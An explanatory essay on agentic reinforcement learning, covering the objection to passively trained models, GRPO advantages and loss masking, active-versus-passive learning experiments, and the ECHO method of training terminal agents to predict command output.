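# Agentic Reinforcement Learning as a Source of First-Person Action-Outcome Data

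## The objection to passively trained models and the training said to answer it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. During pretraining, the first and longest phase of its training, an algorithm feeds it an enormous collection of documents split into short pieces called tokens. The algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the network gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. This training is passive because the network learns from a fixed set of documents that its own outputs did not produce and do not change.

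Developers now use the same models as agents that run commands, browse websites and operate computers. An agent has to choose actions by their effects, and it isn't obvious that a record of other people's actions teaches a model the effects of its own. This doubt has become easier to test since developers added a later training phase called agentic reinforcement learning. In this phase, a language model acts over many steps in an environment, such as a terminal or a browser, and an algorithm updates the model according to how well it did. The phase produces first-person action-outcome data, which are records of what happened when the model being trained, rather than someone else, took an action.

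### The argument in premises

The passive-training objection, as it bears on agents, runs like this:

1. The text from which a language model learns records what other agents did and what came of it.
2. Knowing what follows when others act is not the same as knowing what follows when one acts oneself.
3. Competent agency needs knowledge of what follows when one acts oneself.
4. So a model that has learned only from such text lacks something that competent agency needs.

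This argument is a reconstruction, and its sources each hold different parts of it. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, come closest to premise 2. They work with active inference, a neuroscience theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and acts to bring input and prediction together. On their account, an organism's model of the world has to "capture and control the sensory consequences of action" because the organism's life depends on it, and every intervention tests that model and may prove it wrong. Generative AI systems learn passive models, which face no such test. Pezzulo and colleagues think these systems lack a foundation for genuine understanding. Premise 3 is about competence and needs separate support, because one can accept their view and still expect a passively trained program to be quite good at repairing software. They also suggest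 that future systems might close the gap by learning through engagement with the world before passive training, or instead of it.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from reward), puts the objection more bluntly. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". He said they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objected that a model predicting the next token is predicting what comes next, and that it then updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response.

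That answer fits a model's own half of a conversation. It fits the pretraining text less well, since that text includes pasted terminal sessions and bug reports, where the next token after a command comes from the machine's actual output. Premise 1 must therefore mean that the outcomes in the text belong to somebody else's actions, which leaves the argument resting mostly on premise 2. For many commands, it hardly matters who acted, because a package installer prints much the same lines whoever runs it. It matters more where the effect depends on the actor, for instance on a model's own typical mistakes or on the half-finished state in which its earlier commands left a directory, since other people's logs don't cover those.

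*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes a person whose only sensory input is a feed from dozens of security cameras, and who has to work out which of the figures on the screens is himself. Knowing his own hair colour would help, and waving a hand would also be highly effective.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the same theory as Pezzulo and colleagues and reach a milder verdict. Language models do act, they argue: model output ends up on web pages, users carry out plans that a model wrote for them, other software takes the output as input. What the models of 2023 mostly lacked was perception of the results, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year and little of what the previous one had caused found its way back into training. They call the passivity of language models mostly a matter of degree, and they expected commercial pressure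 to tighten the loop. (They also note that a model's output enters its input on the same footing as everything else, which invites it to mistake its own actions for evidence; that is a separate trouble.)

If the gap is one of degree, training methods can be compared by how much of the loop they close. Kulveit and colleagues listed some minimal ways to close it, including a training environment in which a model's actions influence its reward, but observed that none of them feeds a model's actions after deployment back into later training. Agentic reinforcement learning uses this kind of environment on a far larger scale. It updates a model's weights based on the results of its actions in practice environments before release, but does not by itself let the model learn from what it later does for users.

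### The hope placed in experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, share much of the diagnosis but draw an optimistic conclusion from it. They define experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment, and they expect such data eventually to dwarf everything humans have written. They argue that any fixed procedure for producing data falls behind a learner that keeps improving, while an agent's own data changes as the agent does. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. Their example for agents is execution feedback, in which the model runs code and observes what happens.

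Silver and Sutton's proposal has two further parts that are easy to confuse, grounded reward and a world model. A grounded reward is a signal that comes from the environment itself, such as an exam result or the measured strength of a material, rather than from an expert's opinion about an action nobody has tried. A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict how an environment will respond to an action. Silver and Sutton want agents to plan in terms of their own actions and the causal effect of those actions on the world, and to keep correcting the world model as predictions fail. A system could get steadily better at earning a grounded reward without getting better at predicting what its actions do.

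The essay forecasts agents that act and observe in a continuous stream lasting years, whereas current training, described below, uses short episodes that each start fresh. It does say that present technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is a powerful enough foundation. Five months later, Sutton sounded less sure that language models were the right place to begin. He conceded to Patel that one could in principle start from human knowledge and add the scalable methods afterwards, but said that in practice this had always turned out badly.

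### One attempt at a coding task

In earlier reinforcement learning for language models, an episode lasted one step. The model received a prompt and wrote a response, and a person's preferences or a checking program determined the score. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with agentic reinforcement learning, in which the environment has a state that the model sees only in part. An action may change the state, and the next observation depends on the new state. The reward can arrive when the task is complete or along the way for partial progress.

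Suppose the task is to make a small program pass its test inside a container, which is a disposable, isolated computing environment. The program needs a library to read its settings file, but the library is missing. A successful attempt might go as follows.

1. The model receives the task and writes a command that runs the test.
2. The harness, the software that surrounds the model, executes the command and appends the terminal's output to the transcript. The output is an import error: there is no module named `yaml`.
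3. With the error now in its context, the model writes `pip install pyyaml`. (The library has one name in code and another in the package index, so the obvious command, `pip install yaml`, fails.)
4. The harness runs the installer and appends its report of success.
5. The model runs the test again, the terminal reports a pass, and the model declares the task finished.
6. A verifier, a separate checking program, runs the test and returns an outcome reward: 1 for success, 0 for failure.

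A rollout is the record of such an attempt, with its alternating actions and observations. Observation tokens are the text in the rollout that the environment produced. The rollout is on-policy data because the current version of the model made the attempt. As the model changes, its actions lead to different situations. For example, once the model stops typing `pip install yaml`, its rollouts no longer include the resulting error.

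### From eight attempts to one update

A single reward of 1 carries little information by itself, since the task may have been trivial. A common remedy is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others. For attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the score, called the advantage, is

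*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Say the model tries the coding task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each success therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer, so a single success in eight tries would get about +2.65. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the variance gives about +1.62 and −0.54 for the original group.

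The update then raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failed ones, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability far from its value when the model made the attempts.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a failed attempt that sensibly ran the test first and then repeatedly typed `pip install yaml` gets −0.58 on the sensible part too. The comparison within the group corrects much of this. If all eight attempts began with the same test command, that command gets +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, which nearly cancel. `pip install pyyaml` appears only in the two successes, so nothing offsets its +1.73. GRPO can therefore single out the step that mattered without anyone labelling it. But the comparison only ranks the things the model tried,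 and the text of the import error is not part of the calculation.

Suppose all eight attempts fail. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. The advantage is then zero for all eight attempts, and the task contributes no gradient, meaning no direction in which to change the weights. Eight successes have the same effect. (The original GRPO also penalizes drift away from a reference model, and that term can still move the weights, though the model learns nothing about the task from it.) Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, has two chapters on this problem under the name "advantage collapse".

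Such groups are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls them silent and says most of them occur on very easy or very hard tasks. A model that solves a task once in a hundred tries will produce an all-failure group of eight about 92 percent of the time. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) samples extra tasks and discards the rollouts from those on which the model's attempts all succeeded or all failed, which keeps each batch full of usable comparisons. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, often succeeded in fewer than 15 percent of its attempts at their terminal tasks. The failed attempts were full of file listings, build errors and stack traces produced by the model's own commands, but GRPO gets no training signal from them when every attempt in a group fails.

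### What the loss mask leaves out

Even in a group with mixed results, the model is normally trained on only some of each rollout's tokens, which are selected by a rule called the loss mask. In the coding example, the mask includes the two test commands, the install command and the closing declaration, but excludes the import error, the installer's report and the line that reports a pass. The model still reads the excluded tokens as context, but the update does not aim to change their probability.

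Developers have practical reasons for masking these tokens. The model did not choose the terminal's words, so crediting or blaming it for them makes little sense, and *Selective Rollout* (2026) adds that including them destabilizes training, with large spikes in the gradient when the environment emits unexpected text. *VerlTool* (2025) gives a similar reason, calling observation tokens off-policy with respect to the model. For agents that query databases, *ReToolSQL* (2026) warns that training on returned rows would reward memorizing the contents of particular databases. *Tool-Star* (2025) compares training a 3-billion-parameter model to use several tools with and without the mask on tool results, and reports that the reward quickly collapsed to −1 without it. This contrasts with earlier findings for agents with a single tool, and the paper suggests that feedback from several tools may be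 less stable, so the result may not generalize.

In a failed attempt with an advantage of −0.58, an unmasked GRPO update would lower the probability of the import error message that the terminal actually printed. The model would become worse at predicting a true consequence of its own command because the attempt later went wrong for some other reason. It is therefore sensible to mask observations out of a reward-weighted loss. But these arguments do not show that a model should never learn to predict observations through a different loss, one that always raises the probability of what actually happened.

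Developers also tend to apply this mask when no reward is involved. When they train a model to imitate expert demonstrations, which are action sequences recorded from a person or a stronger model, they usually train it only on the expert's actions. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Mask the Environment* that the assumption behind this has rarely been tested. In their collection of 50,000 terminal demonstrations, observation tokens made up about 45 percent of the text. After training on the actions alone, their models predicted terminal output worse than before. An agent can thus become better at issuing commands while becoming worse at predicting what they return, at least when it learns by imitation.

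A masked observation still has some effect on the weights. The model's probability for `pip install pyyaml` depends on how it processes the preceding error message, so an update that raises that probability also adjusts the weights that process the message. Training can therefore make a model better at using error messages even if it never trains the model to predict them.

### Three routes from an outcome to the model

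The import error in the example can affect the model in three ways, and treating them as one causes a lot of confusion about agentic training.

The model can read the error that `yaml` is missing and write the install command within the same attempt. This takes no training beyond whatever taught the model to read error messages, and the effect ends with the attempt because the next one starts without the message in its context. A passively trained model can do this too, which is one reason an agent's good performance is weak evidence about what its training on actions added.

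The outcome can also reach the model through the reward. Here the weights do change in response to what the model's own actions caused, so the data is fully first-person. But the reward reduces several screens of terminal output, and everything they show about which command caused what, to a 1 or a 0, which GRPO then spreads evenly over every token the model wrote. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* that reinforcement learning teaches agents which actions lead to high rewards but gives little supervision on what those actions do to the environment.

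Finally, the outcome can serve as a prediction target. Training then raises the probability that the model assigns to the import error after the command that runs the test, whether or not the attempt later succeeded. Pretraining does the same with other people's terminal sessions. Doing it with the model's own rollouts requires an extra term in the loss, as in ECHO. Lu and colleagues observe that each step of an ordinary rollout already contains the data for learning what to do (the situation, the action and its advantage) and for learning what happens (the situation, the action and the next observation). Standard training uses the advantage but leaves the observation out of the loss.

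The objection applies to some of these routes more than others. If premise 3 requires only that a model's choices reflect what its own past actions led to, the reward may be enough. If it requires that the model can predict what its own actions will do, then either training on reward must produce that ability as a by-product or training on prediction must teach it directly. Experiments have to settle which of these happens, and they can be classified by three questions. Does the training produce first-person action-outcome data, or is the model learning from someone else's actions? Does the update use that data, and by which route? Does the model also improve in environments it wasn't trained in?

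## Learners that act compared with learners that only watch

A learner can study a complete record of an expert's actions and their outcomes and still misjudge what would happen if it took the same actions itself, when the expert knew something that the record leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) works out the consequences for programs that learn to predict sequences of actions and observations and then act by sampling from their own predictions. A pretrained language model works this way when a developer uses it as an agent without further training.

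### Two buttons and a hidden fact

Take two buttons, A and B, one of which is the right one, with even odds. At the start of each session somebody tells an expert which it is. The expert then presses the right button 90 percent of the time and slips the other 10 percent. An imitator studies thousands of these sessions but never hears what the expert heard. It learns, correctly, that the expert presses A and B equally often overall. It also learns, again correctly, that a press on A is good evidence that A is right. By Bayes' rule,

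*P*(A is right | the expert pressed A) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Now the imitator takes the expert's place, without being told which button is right. Its predictions favour neither button, so it picks one at random, say A. If it treats its own press as it treated the expert's, its probability that A is right rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If it had picked B, it would have become just as confident in B. But the correct probability is still 0.5, because a random choice carries no information about which button is right.

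The remedy is to treat the press as an intervention, which in the mathematics of causation means an action from outside the process that generated the data. The 0.9 and 0.1 in the formula describe how the expert's knowledge led to the expert's presses. They don't apply to a press the imitator chose without that knowledge, so they drop out, and the probability stays at 0.5 until a result arrives.

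If the right button always pays out and the wrong one never does, a single result corrects the mistake. The mistake can last when results are noisy. Suppose the right button pays out 80 percent of the time and the wrong one 20 percent, and the imitator presses A and gets nothing. A failure is four times as likely if A is wrong, so an imitator that treats its press as an intervention lowers its probability that A is right from 0.5 to 0.2. One that treats its press as evidence multiplies the odds by 9 for the press and divides them by 4 for the failure, which gives odds of 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.69. A second failed press on A raises the probability to 0.84, so the imitator grows more confident in A with each failure.

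Ortega and colleagues simulated something similar with a five-armed slot machine and an expert who pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time. They show three sample runs of twenty pulls in which the imitator counts its own pulls as evidence, and in two of them it settles on a wrong arm. In one run it pulls the same bad arm nineteen times and collects five rewards. When the imitator treats its pulls as interventions, it tries more arms early on, and by the end of all three runs it pulls the best arm almost every time.

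Records of the imitator's own presses would not mislead it in this way. In the expert's sessions with the noisy buttons, 74 percent of presses pay out (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If the imitator presses at random and logs the results, it will find that about 50 percent pay out, which is the true rate for a player without the hidden information. So in at least one clear case, knowing what happens when others act differs from knowing what happens when one acts oneself, as the passive-training objection requires. This case depends on a hidden fact that influences both the expert's choice and the result.

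Ortega and colleagues point out that more demonstrations don't fix the problem, even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of actions and results. When the imitator in training picks B and the recorded expert picked A, the rest of that record no longer applies. Switching to a record that begins with B doesn't work either, since the expert in that record may have picked B because it was right. An expert who is present during training can fix the problem by saying what they would do in the situation the imitator has reached.

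How often this matters for an agent at a terminal depends on how much of the expert's knowledge is visible on the screen. An import error is visible to everyone, so an expert who responds to it has no advantage over the imitator. But a maintainer who heard about a bug from a colleague opens the right file at once, and a model that has learned from many such sessions might open a file without knowing where the bug is, then carry on as though it must be there. Ortega and colleagues accept that the effect is negligible when observations are informative enough about what the expert knew.

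Language models can make this mistake, as Kulveit and colleagues noted in passing. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that learns from the trades of an expert with private information, and then predicts a profit from any trade it makes itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) documents a possibly related problem in working models, called "self-conditioning", in which a model makes more errors once its context contains its own earlier errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns helps considerably, but asking it to check its own work does not fully solve the problem. The tasks are simple, such as keeping a running sum, and involve no hidden fact about the world, so if the model infers anything from its errors, it is presumably that the author of the transcript makes mistakes.

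Self-conditioning may not be permanent. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), it did not weaken with size in Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but it disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. It's unclear whether the reasoning itself or the additional training behind it caused this.

### One stream of data for two learners

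Learning by watching can also fail when nothing is hidden from the learner. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) showed this using a design from a 1963 experiment on kittens by Richard Held and Alan Hein.

*Rediscovering Richard Held* recounts how Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark and placed them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten in each pair walked freely, and its movements pulled the other, which could not walk but had an equivalent view. Afterwards the researchers put both on a visual cliff, a surface with an apparent drop on one side. The kittens that had walked distinguished the shallow side from the drop, while the ones they had pulled showed no sign of doing so.

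The interpretation of this famous experiment is disputed. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020) describes a replication in which some passive kittens controlled when their carts moved and others watched moving toy cars. Both groups responded properly at the cliff, which the researchers attributed to attention rather than walking, although the kittens could still move their heads and eyes and so weren't wholly passive. The paper also reports a simpler interpretation of the original result, that the passive kittens could see normally but had no practice in connecting what they saw to their legs. On that interpretation, the experiment reveals less about perception, but the lack of practice would still be a serious deficit for an agent.

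Software allows a much stricter comparison. Ostrovski and colleagues used neural networks that learn to play Atari games by estimating the total future score to expect after each possible joystick action, with later points counting for less. Such a network usually plays the action with the highest estimate and occasionally plays a random one. The researchers used two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. One, the active network, generated all the training data by playing, and both networks learned from that data in identical batches and in the same order. The other, the passive network, played only when the researchers measured its skill, and it never learned from those games.

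Across 57 Atari games, the passive network generally failed to learn from the same experience that was sufficient for the active network. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of situations on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network's estimates for some actions were far too high and kept rising during training.

To check whether different starting weights were the cause, Ostrovski and colleagues ran a version in which both agents started with the same weights. They trained one agent, copied it, and stopped training the original but let it keep playing. The copy then learned from the original's play, which at first matched how the copy itself would have played. Although the copy started out skilled, with only passive training its performance collapsed rapidly in all but the easiest games.

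### The actions that the record leaves out

Ostrovski and colleagues trace the collapse mainly to coverage, meaning which actions in which situations the data contains. Suppose three actions in some situation are worth 10, 6 and 5 points, and the active agent nearly always takes the one worth 10. The data is then enough to estimate that action's value well, but it contains little about the other two, so the network has to extrapolate their values from situations it treats as similar. If it estimates 12 for the action worth 6, an active agent takes that action, scores about 6, and lowers its estimate. A passive learner with the same wrong estimate would also choose that action, but it keeps receiving records of the best one, so nothing corrects the 12 and it continues to prefer the overestimated action.

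Several of their tests support this explanation. When the active agent played more random moves, which put more of the neglected actions into the data, the passive learner came closer to matching its performance. Randomness in the game itself, which adds no new choices, made no substantial difference. Training the passive network for longer on the same data made it perform worse. In the small control tasks where they varied network size, wider networks had a smaller gap, though deeper ones had a larger gap.

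These networks also learn partly from their own estimates, so an error can spread from one situation to another. When the researchers gave the passive network the active network's targets instead, the inflated values disappeared but most of the performance gap remained. They also trained a passive copy by plain regression to predict the scores the original agent went on to get. Its predictions became accurate on the data, but its play still collapsed. How well an agent predicts the outcomes in someone else's log may therefore be a poor measure of how well it will act.

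Ostrovski and colleagues let both networks play and trained the formerly passive one on a mixture of the two sets of games. When 10 to 20 percent of the data was its own, the gap between the networks shrank substantially, and with an even mixture it vanished. However, the copied agent collapsed even though its data matched its own behaviour when passive training began. Its behaviour then changed while the data did not. To be useful, the data has to cover what the learner would do now, which is the reason to prefer on-policy data over a stock of the model's old attempts.

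The same problem appears in systems that learn an explicit world model. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the comparison on 31 simulated control tasks and simple games, using an algorithm that learns to predict its environment and then uses those predictions to train its choices. Passive learners did worse on many tasks, even though the physics of a simulated robot is the same whoever moves it. They exploited errors in the world model and ended up in situations that it predicted badly, where they made more bad choices. In a simple maze, the active agent's final route ran through cells visited a median of 650 times during training, compared with 37 for the route of a passive learner that received the same batches in the same order.

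Chen and colleagues found that adding 10 percent self-generated data at regular intervals brought passive learners up to the active agent's level. Collecting such data only when the world model's errors were unusually large worked about as well and required under 6 percent on average. Passive learners did worse when trained only on expert data, taken from the second half of the active agent's experience, than when trained on all of that experience, because a competent agent visits fewer kinds of situation. Data from an agent that deliberately explored helped, although pure exploration produced too much irrelevant data for the hardest tasks. On some tasks, such as a small version of Space Invaders, the passive learner did no worse than the active agent and even learned faster.

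The problem is therefore a mismatch between the data and the learner. A learner can learn much from a record of someone else's actions if the record is varied enough, but it may learn little from a narrow record of excellent actions.

### Learning to experiment by watching

The results so far concern learners that absorb facts or values from a fixed record and cannot then correct them. A passive learner might instead learn how to find things out. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, ask whether an agent could learn to run new experiments successfully by reading about other people's.

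Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, whose causal links to one another change every episode. The agent first gets five steps in which it can set a variable to a high or low value and see how the others respond. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and must choose which variable to set. The training data comes from an expert who sets each variable in turn and then takes the best action based on the results. The learner only imitates these records and never acts in the environment during training.

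To rule out memorization, Lampinen and colleagues removed from training every causal network in which D influences E, directly or indirectly, leaving 1,277 possible structures. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to raise E. The learner still earned close to the maximum reward. It also matched the expert's choices much better than simpler rules did, such as repeating the intervention that had given the highest value of E or choosing by correlation.

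The ability depended on variety in the records and on acting at test time. With 428 training structures the learner generalized less well, and with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of overfitting. Its performance also fell sharply when the researchers removed the experiments or let it only watch the variables change by themselves. The learner's weights stayed fixed during these tests, so it could use the results of its actions only by reading them in context.

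Lampinen and colleagues see this as complementing Ortega and colleagues' argument, and the button example shows why the two are compatible. The expert who is dangerous to imitate knows the answer before the session starts. The expert in the five-variable task runs its experiments where the imitator can see them, so the record already contains the evidence for its choices by the time they depend on the causal network. If a demonstrator presses A, sees it fail and switches to B, an imitator learns to do the same. Many records on the internet have this form, including scientific papers and accounts of debugging. Lampinen and colleagues argue that such records remain evidence about interventions for someone who only reads them, just as the data in a paper are still experimental data for a reader who didn't run the study.

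The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It played a text game with objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. The player earns a reward for picking the object that is the odd one out in one of these attributes, and must discover which attribute counts. The prompt contained four example games in which the relevant attribute was always one of two, and the test game used the third. Chinchilla could solve the test game, provided the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. This is a fair demonstration that pretraining leaves a model with a usable ability to experiment, but the researchers gave it a lot of help. They chose the best of ten candidate prompts for each condition, and the expert in the examples always tested colour, then shape, then texture.

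When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting once it had found the answer, Chinchilla did far worse on games about texture. Texture was last in the testing order, so the examples no longer showed the expert testing it or failing more than once. Much as in the robot tasks, making the expert more efficient made its examples less useful.

Lampinen and colleagues use small causal networks without loops, and the agent's inputs and outputs fit the number of variables. They leave open whether the approach works in practice without these simplifications. They do not think passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect actively trained models to develop more robust strategies. They also note that a learner shown only successful examples can struggle without some correction when its own behaviour departs from them.

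### From Atari networks to language models

The collapse that Ostrovski and colleagues found has a mechanism that language models mostly lack. An Atari network plays whichever action has the highest estimated value, so one overestimate can make it keep choosing an action it has never tried. A model that imitates text chooses actions according to how likely the author was to take them, so it gives a low probability to an action that nobody takes. GRPO doesn't estimate the value of untried actions either. The Atari results are therefore not a sound basis for predicting that a passively trained language model will fail when it acts in a terminal.

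The general problem of coverage still applies when a model's own wrong commands leave a directory in a half-finished state. How serious this is should depend on the training text. Pretraining includes beginners' questions, failed builds and long arguments about why something doesn't work, so its coverage is closer to that of the exploratory data that helped Chen and colleagues' passive learners. Later fine-tuning to imitate polished expert demonstrations is closer to their expert-only condition. If the analogy holds, a model's own attempts should add more after that kind of fine-tuning than the size of its pretraining would suggest. The finding that wider networks suffer less is encouraging for large models, but a few small control tasks are weak evidence about them.

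Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, provide a more direct test. They trained language models of 770 million parameters to produce responses that a separate preference model favours. In the online condition, the model generated responses throughout training and learned from comparisons between them. The researchers then shuffled all of this data and used it to train a model with the same starting weights. On three of four datasets, this second model performed clearly worse than the online model, despite having seen the same responses. Neither larger models nor a dataset written by the finished, high-performing online model removed the gap between online and offline training. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the data must stay close to the learner's current behaviour but need not match it exactly.

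The simple coverage explanation does not fully account for this result, because total coverage was equal and the order still mattered. The result is consistent with the collapse of the copied Atari agent, where the data stopped changing with the learner. But each episode in these experiments is a single response scored by another model, with no feedback from a terminal or website. The results therefore show the value of training a model on its own outputs, but not what it learns about how those outputs affect an environment.

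Tang and colleagues also ran the comparison without shuffling the data. A model that starts with the same weights and receives the active model's data in the same order goes through the same updates. It ends up as the same model, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware, even though it generated none of the data. Acting therefore helps these systems learn only by selecting data that shows the learner's current mistakes and their consequences. An agent's own rollouts at a terminal can provide the same kind of data, within the limits set by the loss mask.

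## What terminal agents learn about the results of their commands

ECHO, a method from Microsoft Research, removes the loss mask from the terminal's output. Shrivastava and colleagues asked why reinforcement learning trains only on the command when every command gets a response. They trained pairs of agents on the same tasks with the same reward, and one agent in each pair also learned to predict what the terminal would print. The other agent is equally relevant to the passive-training objection because it shows how much a model learns about outcomes from reward alone.

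### The extra term in the loss

Shrivastava and colleagues trained three small open models: Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters), Qwen3-14B (14 billion), and a copy of Qwen3-8B that had already learned to imitate about 15,000 terminal sessions by a stronger model. All three practised on 8,770 tasks in containers, covering data processing, system operations and software development. GPT-5 had solved every task at least once in 16 tries. An attempt could last up to 16 turns and earned a reward of 1 if it passed the unit tests at the end, or 0 if it failed. Training ran for 500 steps, with 16 attempts at each task.

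The comparison runs used GRPO alone. ECHO adds a second term to the loss:

*L*(ECHO) = *L*(GRPO, on action tokens) + λ · *L*(Env, on output tokens)

*L*(Env) = −(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*(output token | everything before it)

Here *N* is the number of observation tokens. An output token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum before the division by *N*, and one that it gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. Unlike an unmasked GRPO update, training on this term raises the probability of whatever the terminal printed even when the attempt failed. Microsoft's *The durable asset is the loop you own. OpenEnv is its protocol* describes the term as reinforcement learning with a constant positive advantage on the output tokens.

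The extra term adds little computation, because the model already computes these probabilities when it processes a rollout. It also lets the model learn from a group in which every attempt fails. In one episode that Microsoft recorded, 4,659 of the 5,247 trainable tokens, or 89 percent, came from the environment.

Shrivastava and colleagues set λ, the weight on the prediction term, to 0.05, although their appendix gives 0.02 for the model that had learned from demonstrations. Values below 0.01 had no reliable effect. At 0.1 the agents stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into useless attempts whose output was easy to predict. The collapse is presumably a side effect of using the same parameters to write commands and predict their output, since the term's targets are the output tokens and it doesn't directly reward commands with predictable results. The researchers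 also excluded the harness's warnings about badly formatted commands from the term, because the model memorized them within about 60 steps.

### More success with the same predictions

Shrivastava and colleagues measured how well each agent predicted the output that followed each command in 2,168 recorded attempts by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They averaged −log *p* over the output tokens, so a lower score means better prediction. Some of the attempts were at 100 new tasks of the kind used in training. The rest were at tasks from two unfamiliar collections, ITD (71 tasks) and TBLite (100 tasks aimed at small models).

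| Tasks | Qwen3-8B, no ECHO | Qwen3-8B, ECHO | Qwen3-14B, no ECHO | Qwen3-14B, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| ITD | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| TBLite | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

An error of 0.29 means that the model gave the correct next token an average probability of about 75 percent (the geometric mean, *e* to the power −0.29). An error of 0.07 corresponds to 93 percent. On ITD, ECHO raised this average for Qwen3-8B from 63 to 73 percent.

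GRPO alone barely changed the error in predicting terminal output. Yet it raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 34.2 to 54.9 percent on the familiar tasks and from 7.0 to 16.2 percent on ITD. So an agent can get much better at completing terminal tasks without getting noticeably better at predicting, token by token, what the terminal will print.

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that have to gather information before they can answer. Their reward rose during training, but they improved only slightly at tracking what they had found out and did not improve at choosing informative actions.

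GRPO may still have taught the agents something about outcomes, because an average over tokens can hide knowledge that matters a great deal for the next decision. Suppose a test run prints 200 tokens and only one of them reveals whether the test passed. If training raises the model's probability for that token from 0.5 to 0.95, the model goes from guessing the result to being nearly certain of it. Its error on that token falls by log(0.95/0.5), or about 0.64, but the average over the whole output falls by only 0.003, which is too little to notice next to an error of 0.29. An agent might also have learned which command works without being able to predict its output, and then its knowledge would appear only in its choice of commands.

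The same averaging makes ECHO's improvement hard to interpret. Some terminal output repeats text already in the context, as when an agent prints a file it has just written, and some has a fixed format. A model can learn to reproduce such text without learning much about what commands do. Zhang and colleagues examined this in models trained to predict the output in expert demonstrations. Every observation in their data began with "New Terminal Output:", and the models improved most on that opening. But they also improved on later tokens, including error messages, so models trained with this kind of loss learn more than the format. Nobody has done the same analysis on ECHO's models.

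It's also unclear how much further the error could fall. On the training tasks it levelled off between 0.05 and 0.10, which Shrivastava and colleagues attribute to details that no model could predict, such as variable file names and byte counts. If they are right, ECHO's error of 0.07 on familiar tasks is about as low as it can go. The remaining error of 0.32 on ITD might come from less predictable output or from gaps in what the model has learned.

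The starting models' scores are evidence against a strong version of the objection. Before any training in these containers, Qwen3-8B typically gave the correct output token a probability between 63 and 75 percent, and the larger Qwen3-14B did better on all three sets. Copying from the context explains some of this, but a model with no knowledge of how a shell responds to commands could hardly score so well. The obvious source of that knowledge is the text the models were trained on.

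### Scores on harder tasks

Prediction is useful to an agent only if it leads to better actions, so Shrivastava and colleagues also tested the agents on TerminalBench-2.0, a public set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. They used a different harness from the one in training. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded.

| Starting model | Training | Familiar | ITD | TBLite | TerminalBench-2.0 |
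|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 34.2 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 1.57 |
| | GRPO | 54.9 | 16.2 | 9.5 | 2.70 |
| | ECHO | 63.7 | 18.9 | 11.4 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B after demonstrations | None | 38.5 | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.62 |
| | GRPO | 63.5 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 7.64 |
| | ECHO | 73.1 | 22.7 | 12.9 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 35.3 | 12.1 | 5.7 | 4.27 |
| | GRPO | 60.3 | 17.9 | 9.8 | 5.17 |
| | ECHO | 65.0 | 19.8 | 15.1 | 10.79 |

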